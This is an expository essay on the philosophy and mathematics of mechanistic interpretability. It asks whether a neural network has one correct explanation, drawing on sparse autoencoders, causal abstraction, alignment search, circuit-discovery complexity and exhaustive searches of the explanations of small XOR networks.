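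Theories can predict well while describing things that do not exist, which weakens even the conclusion about existence. In the early nineteenth century, Augustin Fresnel's theory of light correctly implied a bright spot in the middle of a disc's shadow, although he thought light was a vibration in an ether, which physicists no longer believe exists. Ayonrinde and Jaburi are also cautious about applying step 6. They suggest that a circuit's success in a statistical test is evidence of explanatory faithfulness, but concede that the tests researchers run may be much too weak to justify that conclusion.

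### Concepts, aims and scales of precision

In the same paper, Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that the best explanation depends on the person who wants it, because explanations are theory-laden (they depend on the concepts and assumptions of whoever produces them) and value-laden (they depend on what that person wants to do).

Sparse autoencoders illustrate theory-ladenness. Anyone who uses one assumes that a network represents each feature as a direction in its activations and that few features are active at once, even though nobody specifies which features it should find. Some popular designs also assume that a feature with a small activation is rarely important. Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't think better engineering can remove such assumptions, because without any there is no way to choose among the many ways of splitting up the same data.

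They illustrate value-ladenness with "Dmitry's Koan", a saying by the interpretability researcher Dmitry Vaintrob that there is "only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision". A rough explanation may be enough to monitor or steer a model, while a guarantee of safety needs a much finer one. At the finest scale, an explanation would include a lot of noise.

Nora Belrose, another interpretability researcher, suggested adding that precision needs a metric. Suppose one explanation predicts a model's score exactly for 99 sentences out of 100 and is wrong by 10 points for the last, while another is wrong by half a point for every sentence. The first has the smaller average error (0.1 against 0.5), but the second has the smaller maximum error (0.5 against 10). People who care about typical behaviour and people who fear a rare disaster will disagree about which explanation is more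 precise, without either group being mistaken.

The idea that a network has a single ur-explanation seems to conflict with the idea that the best explanation depends on the interpreter. The monist reply about "Mary" removes most of this conflict, because there could be one ur-explanation of which different people need different parts. When Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that no general method could find explanations that are best for all purposes, they deny only that the best explanation is the same for every purpose.

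But the koan also applies to the ur-explanation, which has to be a compression, since otherwise it would be the trace. Suppose that an attention head copies a name in 98 percent of sentences and behaves irregularly in the rest. At a coarse scale, the ur-explanation is that the head copies names. At a finer scale it includes a list of exceptions, and at the finest it is hard to distinguish from the trace. The network therefore has a series of ur-explanations. A monist can accept this and claim that there is exactly one once the network, inputs, precision and metric are fixed, which would still be uniqueness. But the interpreter has to supply the precision and the metric, which are not in the network's file, so the network doesn't contain its own explanation in quite the way the theory implies.

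### The "one true decomposition"

Ayonrinde and Jaburi at least agree that there is a correct explanation to find. Williams and colleagues reject the assumption that a complex system has a single natural division into parts, regardless of what anyone wants to explain. They call this assumption "the one true decomposition" and see it in a 2025 survey of the field's open problems, which describes the aim of "carving neural networks at their joints".

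Williams and colleagues argue from biology, where mechanisms contain other mechanisms. An account of a brain circuit may treat the firing of a nerve cell as a simple event, while a lower-level account explains the firing by the opening and closing of ion channels. Both accounts are mechanistic, and the lower one is not more real. Which level matters depends on the researcher's goals. They conclude that researchers should judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention, rather than by how well it mirrors the network's "real" structure.

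The premises are plausible, but nested mechanisms give a system compatible explanations at different levels, not several correct explanations at the same level. The ion-channel account only explains a step that the circuit account includes without explaining. Likewise, under causal abstraction, the formal theory that Williams and colleagues cite in support, a high-level and a low-level description can both be true of the same network.

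Decompositions that cross one another would be better evidence of rival explanations than decompositions that nest. A company can divide its staff by department or by city, and neither division is a finer version of the other. Similarly, one researcher might divide a language model into attention heads while another divides it into features that are each spread over many heads. A full description of the company can list everyone's department and city. Likewise, the two decompositions of the model, though at about the same level of detail, would be rivals only if they implied different things about what causes what.

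The proposed test for decompositions also depends on the network's real structure more than Williams and colleagues suggest. If altering a part reliably changes the output as an explanation predicts, the part does have that effect. Usefulness for intervention therefore can't replace accuracy about causes, although it can help researchers decide which causes to describe.

### The case for a coordinated investigation

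Kästner and Crook also think of mechanisms as nested, but they see the whole hierarchy as a single comprehensive explanation for researchers to work towards. They criticize most research on explaining AI for using a "divide-and-conquer" strategy, with a separate tool for each kind of question. The popular tool LIME, for example, estimates which parts of an input mattered most to one classification. Kästner and Crook doubt that any number of such answers would add up to an account of how the system works, because each tool picks up one kind of information and nothing connects the results.

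People found that they could make CLIP, a model that learnt to match images with text, classify an apple as a phone by sticking a paper label with the word "phone" on the apple. Ordinary reliability testing had not predicted this. A tool that highlights the label as important shows that CLIP relied on it, but not why. Researchers who studied the model's internals found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which made the mistake easy to explain and similar mistakes easy to predict.

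Kästner and Crook recommend working as biologists do. Researchers break a capacity into simpler ones, look for the parts responsible for each, test the result by intervention, and revise it as evidence from different methods comes in. Their main example is a study of curve detection in the image classifier InceptionV1, published in the online journal *Distill* by Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and others. The team generated images that strongly activated each neuron in the early layers and sorted the neurons into families by what they seemed to detect. They then traced the connections of the curve detectors back to the input. Although the circuit has about 50,000 parameters across five layers, it can be described briefly as simple edge filters combining into lines and rough curves, which then combine into curves.

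The study tested two rival explanations at a single level, that the neurons detected curves in general or that they detected particular curved objects. The neurons responded to artificial curves regardless of colour or fill, which counted against the second explanation. One member of the team then set the weights of a new circuit by hand, following the description, and its responses closely resembled those of the original.

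Kästner and Crook consider this a severe test, one that the explanation would probably have failed if it were false. It shows that the described algorithm is enough to produce the responses. Whether it also shows that InceptionV1 uses that algorithm depends on how many other algorithms would produce similar responses, which the hand-built circuit can't show. The circuit also covers only a fraction of the early part of one image classifier, which is little compared with the "holistic" explanation that Kästner and Crook want.

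### Whether large models are too complex to explain

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott doubt that anyone can extend such work to the largest models. In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), they point out that the weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind takes up perhaps a kilobyte, or about a paragraph. The ratio is more than a billion to one. If such a short explanation existed, they argue, engineers could probably have built a far smaller model. They quote the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who similarly said in 2018 that if simple rules were enough to recognise pedestrians, programmers would have solved the problem long ago.

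Hendrycks and Hiscott, like Lillicrap and Kording, think that a short explanation has to leave out much of what a model has learnt, and they add that the unusual cases it omits are often the dangerous ones. They also cite the field's record. Google DeepMind researchers spent months studying one task in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, and found a group of components that seemed responsible for it. When the researchers changed the task's format slightly, those components accounted for less of the model's performance.

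Kästner and Crook had answered a version of the argument from size a year earlier. They wrote that nobody has to examine parameters one at a time, because a single pattern can involve thousands of parameters and the same pattern can recur many times. Software may do some of the work, and a fairly abstract description is enough for many purposes. Their figures suggest roughly how long a full explanation would be. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion parameters, 3.5 million times as many as the curve circuit. If every 50,000 parameters needed three sentences, the explanation would be about ten million sentences long, or well over a thousand books. Recurring patterns could shorten it and irregular ones could lengthen it. People could still use an explanation of that length without anyone reading all of it, as they do with libraries.

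A short explanation of a model also does not imply that the model could be made smaller. A telephone directory is long because it contains many numbers, yet one sentence explains how to find a number in it. Similarly, a short account of how a language model stores and retrieves facts would not make the model smaller, because the account would not contain the facts. Hendrycks and Hiscott make a good case that no brief explanation can cover everything a large model does, but not that a brief explanation of its organisation is impossible.

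They propose studying models from the top down, as meteorologists study weather without following individual molecules. They favour representation engineering, an approach Hendrycks helped to develop, which looks for patterns of activity across many neurons. Much of this disagreement is about what "mechanistic" means. Kästner and Crook count representation engineering as a kind of mechanistic interpretability, and Williams and colleagues reject the charge of reductionism, arguing that mechanisms exist at high levels as well as low ones.

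A more worrying possibility is that the ur-explanation uses concepts that people cannot grasp at all, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi call "alien concepts". The weak form of their Principle of Explanatory Optimism is that people can understand most of what is important for the behaviour of an intelligent system, provided the system isn't beyond a certain kind of complexity, which they leave undefined. They offer no argument for the principle and describe it as a conjecture on which the field depends. Kästner and Crook are more confident, because scientists have often invented new concepts when the old ones did not fit. A network's only correct explanation could be both enormous and unintelligible, so neither the size of a model nor the strangeness of its concepts bears on whether it has just one correct explanation.

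### Choosing between competing explanations

Two research teams studied how small networks perform the same algorithmic task and proposed contradictory mechanisms for the same model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) begin *Evaluating Explanations* with this case and ask how to choose between such explanations. Their Explanatory Virtues Framework draws on four traditions in the philosophy of science to list properties they consider signs that an explanation is true.

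The Bayesian tradition contributes measures based on probability. Accuracy is the probability that an explanation E gives to the data already observed. Precision is high if E makes definite predictions that rule out a great deal. The framework also considers how probable E was before anyone saw the data. A further measure, co-explanation, is the degree to which E accounts for observations together rather than one by one:

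CoEx(E) = log [ P(x₁, …, xₙ | E) / (P(x₁ | E) × … × P(xₙ | E)) ]

Suppose that E describes two neurons as copies of one signal, which is on half the time. If the neurons were independent and each was on half the time, both would be on with probability ¼. Under E, that probability is ½, which is twice as high, so E gains one bit of co-explanation when both are on.

Consistency, simplicity and fruitfulness are criteria from Thomas Kuhn's account of how scientists choose theories. An explanation is fruitful if it succeeds with data that nobody had when it was devised. Simplicity can mean the number of things an explanation posits, the length of its description, or the length of the shortest program that generates it. The nomological tradition, which explains events by general laws, favours explanations that use principles that hold for neural networks in general.

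The physicist David Deutsch contributes the idea that a good explanation is hard to vary, so that nobody can easily adjust it to fit whatever turns up. Ayonrinde and Jaburi express this as a score in which k(E) is the complexity of the explanation:

hv(E) = log Acc(E) − k(E)

An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit raises its score, that is, if it is at a local maximum of the score. A function can have many local maxima, so several very different explanations of one network may all be hard to vary.

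When virtues conflict, the framework gives only partial guidance. To be a candidate, an explanation must be falsifiable and describe causal mechanisms. Among candidates, the most important virtues are simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary. Other things being equal, researchers should prefer the explanation with more virtues, but this doesn't decide between a simpler explanation and a more fruitful one, because both virtues are in the top group. The three kinds of simplicity can also rank explanations differently. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the framework pluralist, but it is pluralist about the criteria for choosing between explanations and doesn't imply that a network has several correct ones.

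The score for being hard to vary sets how much added accuracy makes up for added complexity, so one could try to use it to compare rival explanations that differ greatly. Suppose a short explanation takes 20 bits to state and gives the data a probability of 2⁻³⁰, while a longer one takes 40 bits and gives the data a probability of 2⁻¹⁰. With logarithms to base 2, both score −50. If researchers then run the network on twice as many inputs and each explanation fits the new data as well as the old, the short explanation scores −80 and the longer one −60.

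Researchers can run a network on as many inputs as they like, so the total penalty for an explanation that makes errors at a steady rate keeps growing. The list of weights makes no errors, and its only penalty is for its length, which is fixed. With enough data, it therefore scores better than every imperfect explanation. Researchers who want something more useful than the weights have to decide how much data to count or how large an error to ignore, and the network doesn't determine that choice.

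## Mathematical results on when an explanation is unique

If researchers agree on how much data to count and how large an error to ignore, whether exactly one explanation remains is a mathematical question. The answer depends on what they can observe and what they assume.

*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) defines an equivalence class as a set of hypotheses that nobody can tell apart by interacting with the model. A quantity is identifiable up to an equivalence class if it has the same value for every hypothesis in the class and different values for hypotheses outside it. Measuring the quantity identifies the class but not a particular hypothesis within it. An explanation is unique only if its class has no other members.

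The classes depend on which interactions are possible. Joshi and colleagues give the example of two iron filings, one of them magnetised, which look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet. Likewise, the rule "Q multiplies the inputs" predicts the same activations as the XOR network's real rule for Q until someone tries inputs other than 0 and 1.

### A rotated code

An autoencoder consists of an encoder, which turns data into a code, and a decoder, which turns the code back into data. Training reduces the reconstruction error, the difference between the original data and the decoder's output. Suppose the data are pictures described by two numbers, the brightness of the left half and of the right half, and the code simply copies them as z₁ and z₂. Rotating this code by 45 degrees gives

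w₁ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2 and w₂ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2

A new decoder can undo the rotation before doing anything else:

z₁ = (w₂ + w₁)/√2 and z₂ = (w₂ − w₁)/√2

For a picture with brightness 3 on the left and 1 on the right, the original code is (3, 1) and the rotated code is about (1.41, 2.83). The new decoder recovers 3 and 1 from the rotated code. This works for every picture, so the reconstruction error is unchanged. But w₁ now measures the contrast between the halves, and w₂ measures the overall brightness. Rotating by any other angle also leaves the error unchanged, so the equivalence class defined by reconstruction error alone contains infinitely many codes.

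Sparse autoencoders use a sparsity penalty proportional to |z₁| + |z₂|. For a picture with brightness 1 on the left and 0 on the right, this sum is 1 for the original code and 1.41 for the rotated code. If both halves have brightness 1, the sum is 2 for the original code but still 1.41 for the rotated code, whose contrast coordinate is 0. The penalty therefore favors one code over the other, depending on which pictures are common.

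Minimizing the sum of the coordinates' absolute values doesn't always give a single best code. Swapping the two coordinates or reversing a sign never changes the sum, but this is only relabelling. Codes that differ by more than relabelling can also tie. Suppose half the pictures have brightness (1, 0) and the other half (0.71, 0.71). The original code gives a sum of 1 for the first kind and 1.41 for the second, while the code rotated by 45 degrees gives 1.41 for the first and 1 for the second. No other angle has a lower total, so there are two best codes, and their coordinates mean different things. An exact tie would be a coincidence in real data, but near a tie a small change in the data can change which code is best.

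The code with the lowest sparsity penalty may also be the wrong one, because sparsity identifies the hidden causes only if they are sparse. Suppose two lamps with separate switches each light one half of the picture, and each is on 90% of the time. The average penalty is 1.8 for the code that represents the lamps and about 1.4 for the code that represents contrast and overall brightness. Minimizing the penalty therefore selects contrast and brightness, although the lamps produced the data.

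Joshi and colleagues conclude that training a sparse autoencoder produces a sparse description of the training data but doesn't establish that it is the only one. They add that automatically written descriptions of features can score well even on random structure. Experiments are needed to measure how far separately trained dictionaries agree.

### Recovering hidden variables

Hidden variables produce the data but do not appear in it. In 1999 Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen proved that if the data may depend on the hidden variables in any nonlinear way, knowing that those variables are independent of one another isn't enough to recover them, because many different sets of independent variables fit the same data. In 2019 Francesco Locatello and co-authors proved a similar result for methods that try to learn "disentangled" codes, in which each coordinate follows one factor of variation.

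The normal distribution, or bell curve, shows why. If z₁ and z₂ are independent and both have a standard normal distribution, a plot of the data is a round cloud, which looks the same after any rotation. The rotated variables, w₁ and w₂, are therefore also independent and standard normal. For other continuous distributions, one can stretch and squeeze each variable until it is normal, rotate the pair, and then reverse the first step. The new variables have exactly the same joint distribution as the old ones, but each is a mixture of both old ones. More data would not distinguish the two sets of variables, because they predict the same data.

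Extra assumptions can restore uniqueness. One classical set is that the data depend linearly on independent hidden variables, at most one of which is normally distributed. Suppose each lamp's brightness is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The cloud is now a square, and rotating it by 45 degrees gives a diamond. Contrast and overall brightness are not independent, because large contrasts occur only when overall brightness is near the middle of its range. The lamps are the only independent pair, except that their order, sign and scale can change.

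Another kind of assumption concerns how the data change. Comparing two texts can isolate the concepts that differ between them. Joshi and colleagues describe sparse shift autoencoders, which use pairs of texts that differ in an unknown number of concepts. If its assumptions hold, the method provably recovers the concepts that vary, up to their order and scale. But it can't separate sentiment from topic if the two always change together in the pairs.

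These impossibility theorems apply to people who only observe, but interpretability researchers can also intervene. Joshi and colleagues give the example of an activation pattern that predicts whether a language model will refuse a request. The pattern might cause refusals, or an earlier layer might encode something else that affects both the pattern and the refusals. Researchers can distinguish these cases by overwriting the pattern and counting refusals. If the refusals change, the pattern affects them under the test conditions, but it may not be the only mechanism behind them, and it may not affect refusals of new kinds of request.

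### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction makes precise the idea that an algorithm and a network respond alike to interventions. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe both as causal models, which consist of variables and a rule for computing each variable from others. Call the network L and the algorithm H. A map τ translates states of the network into states of the algorithm, and a map ω does the same for interventions. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if

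τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every intervention i that ω translates, where "Run" gives the values of all the variables once the computation has finished. Mathematicians draw this as a diagram with two routes between opposite corners. One route intervenes on the network, runs it and translates the result. The other translates the intervention first and then runs the algorithm. The diagram "commutes" if both routes always end in the same place.

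Geiger and colleagues give a small example in which the algorithm has four inputs, each 0 or 1. B₁ is 1 if the first two inputs are equal, B₂ is 1 if the last two are equal, and the output C is 1 if B₁ and B₂ are equal. The network has two layers of four neurons between its inputs and its output. In the first layer, one neuron computes x₁ − x₂ and another computes x₂ − x₁, both replacing negative results with 0. Their activations are the same only if x₁ and x₂ are equal, so τ maps this pair of neurons to B₁. Another pair compares the last two inputs in the same way, and τ maps it to B₂.

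For the inputs 0, 0, 1, 0, B₁ is 1 and B₂ is 0, so C is 0. If we replace the activations of the second pair of neurons with those from a run in which the last two inputs are equal, both activations are then 0, and the network's output changes to the one that τ maps to C = 1. Setting B₂ to 1 in the algorithm also gives C = 1, so the two interventions agree.

Nothing in the algorithm corresponds to the network's second layer. An abstraction may ignore such distinctions as long as the remaining variables respond correctly. A coarser algorithm that computes C from the inputs in a single step is also an abstraction of this network, and so is the network itself, so all three descriptions are true. Geiger and colleagues think any account of computation should allow this, since people already describe computations at several levels. For example, "stochastic gradient descent" names a general method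 for training networks, Adam is a particular version of it, and an actual run of Adam also needs a learning rate.

The three descriptions explain the circuit at different levels and are compatible, so a monist can accept them all. Another circuit from the same paper comes closer to having two explanations at the same level. In it, D₁ is 1 if the first two inputs are equal, D₂ computes the final answer from all four inputs, and C copies D₂. No variable in this circuit records whether the last two inputs are equal. Yet an exact, reversible translation turns it into the earlier algorithm, with B₁ equal to D₁ and B₂ equal to 1 whenever D₁ and D₂ agree.

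The translation preserves every result but changes which interventions count as simple. Fixing B₂ at 1 in the earlier algorithm corresponds to making D₂ copy D₁ in the new circuit, which replaces one of the circuit's rules with another rule rather than a fixed value. Which variables a system has therefore depends partly on which operations the investigator treats as basic. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning* (2026) makes the related point that two models can agree exactly under corresponding interventions, yet this agreement doesn't show where the lower-level model represents each higher-level variable. To show that, researchers need a stricter definition that assigns each variable its own separate set of parts.

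### Distributed alignment search

In the example, each variable of the algorithm has its own neurons. In most trained networks the information about a variable is spread over many neurons that also carry other information. Distributed alignment search, a method by Geiger and other co-authors, looks for new coordinates in which the variables are separate. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, describe how it works:

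1. Choose an algorithm, a layer of the network, and the number of coordinates to assign to each of the algorithm's variables.
2. Apply a reversible function φ, the alignment map, to the layer's activations on a base input and on a source input.
3. Replace the coordinates assigned to one variable in the base run with those from the source run.
4. Reverse φ to get ordinary activations again, and let the network finish its calculation.
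5. Adjust φ, but not the network, until the outputs match what the algorithm gives after the same swap.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the fraction of test cases in which the outputs match after training. In the original method, φ is a rotation, like the one applied to the autoencoder's code. Here, however, interventions help to choose the angle, because swapping the contrast coordinate has different effects from swapping the left-half coordinate.

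For indirect object identification (IOI), Sutter and colleagues tested an algorithm whose only inner variable records the order of the names. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the order is ABBA and the answer is the first name, Mary. If the giver were Mary, the order would be ABAB and the answer would be the second name, John. They copied the coordinates for this variable from an ABAB sentence with other names into the sentence about Mary and John. If the network follows the algorithm, its answer should change from "Mary" to "John".

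### What an unrestricted map can fit

The definition of causal abstraction does not require φ to be a rotation. Sutter and colleagues proved that if φ can be any reversible function, then every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that performs the task, under five assumptions:

- it is possible to list all the inputs, as it is for strings of text;
- no two inputs produce the same activations in any layer;
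- in every layer, some pattern of activations leads to each possible output;
- the order of the algorithm's steps can fit the order of the network's layers;
- the network gives the right answers.

The result covers only the swaps that researchers use in practice, in which the new values come from actual inputs or from earlier swaps. If every input produces a different pattern of activations, a complicated enough map can recover the input from its pattern and compute any variable in the algorithm. When a swap produces a new combination of variables, the map can convert it into activations that lead to the algorithm's output for that combination. The map is in effect an enormous look-up table, and Sutter and colleagues describe it as an extreme form of overfitting.

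The second assumption fails in the XOR network, where the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) produce the same activations in P and Q. An algorithm that records whether the first input is on treats these inputs differently, so no map applied to P and Q can make it fit. Large models rarely produce the same activations for different inputs. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random starting weights almost certainly never does, provided its numbers have unlimited precision.

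The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that it can be learned from a limited set of examples. To test whether it can, the team replaced the rotation with a small reversible neural network. In the first task, a network was given four short lists of numbers and had to determine whether the statements "the first two lists match" and "the last two match" have the same truth value. With linear maps, accuracy for the natural two-step algorithm fell sharply in the network's third layer. Earlier researchers could have read this drop as evidence about where the network computes its intermediate results. With the nonlinear map, accuracy was close to perfect in every layer. Even for a network with random weights, the most complex map reached more than 80 percent accuracy, compared with about 50 percent for guessing.

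They then tried indirect object identification in Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the models with at least 160 million parameters learn the task, but the nonlinear map aligned the name-order algorithm with every model, and the alignment was perfect when the models still had their random starting weights. An untrained model can't be using the name order to find the indirect object. It does preserve the information in the sentence, and the map had learnt to compute the name order from it.

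For one algorithm, which stores the whole first list of numbers and then computes the answer in one step, accuracy stayed around 50 percent whatever the map. Further tests suggested that the map was too small, since the network's activations did seem to contain the list. A more important limit was that accuracy fell to a low level when the test sentences used different names from those used to train the map. The map had therefore learnt how to handle particular names and not name order in general.

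### Restricting the map

The theorem does not apply if φ must be linear. But requiring linearity assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a network encodes each variable along straight directions in its activations, and there is growing evidence of exceptions. Sutter and colleagues describe the resulting problem as the non-linear representation dilemma, in which a linear map may miss variables that the network uses, a powerful map may find variables that the network doesn't use, and there is no principled way to choose a map in between.

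Sutter and colleagues' results give some informal support to linear maps. As the largest Pythia model learnt the task, the linear map's accuracy rose with the model's performance, whereas the most complex map was nearly perfect throughout. They say this inclines them towards the linear hypothesis, but that they can't turn the intuition into an argument. In some cases the linear map scored higher than the model, which suggests that the map too had learnt part of the task.

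Geiger and colleagues connect the difficulty to an older problem in the philosophy of computation. Early accounts held that a physical system implements a computation if some mapping matches the system's states to the computation's. Critics replied that such mappings are so easy to find that implementing a computation becomes trivial. David Chalmers responded by requiring that the system's parts have the same causal relations as the parts of the computation. Causal abstraction develops this idea, but allowing unrestricted maps brings back the triviality problem. Geiger and colleagues argue that generalisation and prediction offer the best way to approach the question of which mappings to permit.

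Such a standard would reject the map that Sutter and colleagues trained, because the map failed on unfamiliar names. However, the map worked on new test sentences whose names it had seen, so researchers have to specify how different the new cases must be. Nobody has proved that the standard would leave only one algorithm. It removes look-up tables from the equivalence class, but two general algorithms could both pass.

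A linear map isn't always safe either. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, imagine adding one neuron to a language model that chooses correctly between "is" and "are". The neuron records whether the subject of the sentence is male or female, and nothing later in the model uses it. Suppose its activation g is −3 for "the man" and 3 for "the woman", and that another direction n, which does control the verb, is −1 for singular and 1 for plural. A 45-degree rotation gives the coordinates

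u = (n + g)/√2 and v = (n − g)/√2

Copying u from a sentence about a woman into a sentence about a man changes u from −2.83 to 1.41 and leaves v at 1.41, so g is now 0 and n is 2. The model then chooses "are". The apparent connection between gender and the number of the verb exists only in the rotation, and the paper calls it a parasite feature. In experiments, the paper found such features with linear maps in two tasks, grammatical agreement and two-digit addition.

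High interchange intervention accuracy is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation. Detecting a parasite requires separate evidence that the model doesn't normally connect the two directions. The paper gives conditions that should usually be enough to show this, but notes that it is hard to define what it means for two directions in a network to operate independently. Any claim that a feature is spurious depends on that definition.

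### Interpretability relative to a user

The alignment map does not show whether a person can understand the algorithm. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, include the person in their definition of interpretability. They hypothesise that a model is interpretable to a given user if it has four symmetries, which are transformations that leave some structure unchanged.

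The basic one, inference equivariance, also takes the form of a commuting diagram. Translating an input into the user's terms and letting the user predict the answer must give the same result as running the model and translating its answer. Checking this for every input is infeasible even for 10-by-10-pixel black-and-white images, of which there are about 10³⁰. Information invariance therefore requires the model to work from a much smaller summary that keeps everything relevant to the answer. Concept-closure invariance requires the model's concepts to apply to the same things as the user's, as "black" and "noir" do. Structural invariance requires the model to have a form that the user can reason with.

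Barbiero and colleagues illustrate the last requirement with a version of XOR that outputs a probability. The model computes

α(x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂) + β

and converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. A student who thinks only in weighted sums can't represent this, because each input raises the probability by itself but both together lower it again. A researcher who can also use the term max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) can represent it exactly. For inputs of 0 and 1 this term equals x₁x₂, so the researcher gives it a weight of −2α. The same model is interpretable to the researcher and not to the student.

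The example also shows how specifying the user can make an explanation unique. The researcher's formula has four adjustable numbers, and the four input pairs determine all of them. If the researcher could also use the product x₁x₂, infinitely many formulas would fit, since any split of −2α between the two terms gives the same answers. The definition requires only that at least one suitable mental model exists.

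Barbiero and colleagues argue that a universal definition of interpretability can include the user as a variable. They are responding to the machine learning researcher Kevin Murphy's view that interpretability will never have a universal mathematical definition because it depends on the user and the task. Their answer is fair, but their framework takes the user's possible mental models as given, and identifying those models is a large part of the practical problem. They also don't prove that four symmetries are enough. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) extends the approach from defining interpretability to building interpretable models, and reports language models that perform as well as equivalent opaque ones. Even if that succeeds, building networks to have one agreed interpretation is no evidence that ordinary networks have one.

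### Answers that exist but are hard to find

In the rotated-code example, anyone can find a code with the lowest reconstruction error, but infinitely many others have the same error. Reducing their number requires another assumption or another kind of evidence, not more computing power. Other questions have exactly one answer, but nobody can compute it.

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied how hard it is to find circuits in multilayer perceptrons, treating each neuron as a unit. One of their questions is whether a network contains a circuit of at most a given size that, run alone, produces the network's output for one particular input. Checking every subset of neurons would answer this, but 100 neurons have about 10³⁰ subsets, and checking a billion subsets a second would take about forty trillion years.

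Adolfi and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete. Nobody knows a method for solving any NP-complete problem that avoids such explosive growth in every case, and most computer scientists believe none exists. The problem remains hard even if the network must be shallow or the circuit small, or if an approximate answer is acceptable in any of the five senses the paper considers. If the circuit has to match the network on all possible inputs instead of just one, the problem belongs to a class that researchers believe is even harder.

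Regardless of these results, a finite network that produces an output always contains at least one smallest circuit for it, even if that circuit is the whole network. It may contain several, as in the toy model with two identical chains. Counting all the sufficient circuits would be the most direct way to find out how many explanations of this kind there are. The count has a single correct value, but Adolfi and colleagues proved that computing it is also intractable. The same is true of counting only the minimal circuits, from which no set of neurons can be removed without changing the result.

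Some easier problems can be solved efficiently, such as finding a quasi-minimal circuit. Such a circuit reproduces the network's output and contains at least one known neuron whose removal changes that output, though its other neurons may be superfluous. An algorithm can find one by deleting neurons from the full network one at a time until the output changes, then restoring the last neuron deleted. But the result depends on the order of deletion. In a network with two identical chains, deleting the first chain leaves a circuit in the second, and vice versa. Because the procedure always returns one circuit, it can give the false impression that only one exists.

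Adolfi and colleagues think this explains much of the inconsistency in experiments. A popular automatic method tests components one by one and removes those whose removal has little effect. It runs too fast to solve the hard problems in general, but it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. They would therefore expect its circuits to contain unnecessary parts, to vary with the settings, and to fail on inputs outside the test set.

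The hardness results describe the worst case, and trained networks might have regular structure that makes their circuits easier to find. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility but say the evidence so far is against it. They suggest translating some of the problems into logical puzzles for which good software already exists. For a network of only a few neurons, a computer can check every subset and count the circuits that pass.

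## Small networks in which every explanation can be checked

Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two inputs, two layers of three neurons and one output to compute XOR, then had a computer search for every explanation that met the field's usual standards. The search found more than 45,000 explanations, although the network has only 18 connections. Researchers who analyze small networks by hand usually propose one explanation each, and further work has settled some of their disagreements.

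### Every explanation of an XOR network

Interpretability researchers generally work in one of two orders. Some find a circuit first and then work out what it computes. The computer followed this order by running every possible circuit as a network in its own right and keeping the 85 that gave the right answer for every test input. It then searched for ways to interpret each circuit as a set of logic gates, such as AND and OR. For each neuron, it looked for a boundary between activations that count as 0 and activations that count as 1, and for a gate that produces those values from the values of the neurons before it. An interpretation is a choice of boundary and gate for every neuron in the circuit. The 85 circuits averaged 535.8 interpretations each.

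Other researchers choose an algorithm first and then look for it in the network. XOR has 56 formulas that use only AND, OR and NOT and are at most three steps deep. Méloux and colleagues tried two of them on this network. For each formula, they tested every way of assigning the intermediate steps to groups of neurons and kept the assignments with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, meaning that swapping activations between runs always had the effect the formula predicted. After they discarded assignments contained in larger ones, 159 remained, including some for each formula.

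The number of explanations grows quickly with the size of the network. As layer size increased from two neurons to five, the median rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first search. These medians exclude networks in which a search found nothing. The circuit-first figures are undercounts because the search covered only circuits that omit at least 30 percent of the network. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2 percent had exactly one assignment of an algorithm to neurons.

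Spare capacity seems to be part of the reason a network has more than one explanation. When a network of fixed size had to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations per gate fell as the number of gates rose to four, then showed no clear change. Changes to training helped less. Adding noise to the training inputs cut the average number of circuits from 52 to 29, but the average number of interpretations rose from 107,000 to 285,000. Even some untrained networks that happened to compute a gate had more than one explanation.

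Nobody can search a much larger network exhaustively, but Méloux and colleagues searched part of one. They trained a network with about 117,000 weights to tell handwritten zeros from ones in the MNIST dataset, then searched only its last four layers, which have three, three, three and one neurons. They found 3,209 circuits there that reproduce the network's answers. Each can be joined to the untouched earlier layers, so the whole network has at least 3,209 circuits. All the variation among them is in the last 21 weights, so we learn little about how many ways there are to explain the rest of the network.

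### How many of the explanations differ in substance

Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they have the same goal and follow the same strategy but propose different algorithms, or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. By this definition, most of the 45,000 conflict. Whether they conflict about anything important is another matter, and the paper's appendix makes it possible to check one case, because it lists all 24 interpretations of a five-neuron circuit from another XOR network. Here are two of them, in words:

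| Neuron | First account | Second account |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, neuron 1 | "not both" | "neither" |
| Layer 1, neuron 2 | "neither" | "not both" |
| Layer 2, neuron 1 | "both or neither" | "both" |
| Layer 2, neuron 2 | "not both" | "exactly one" |
| Output | the opposite of layer 2, neuron 1 | a copy of layer 2, neuron 2 |

Both accounts give the right answer for all four input pairs, but they seem to conflict because they differ on which neuron determines the output.

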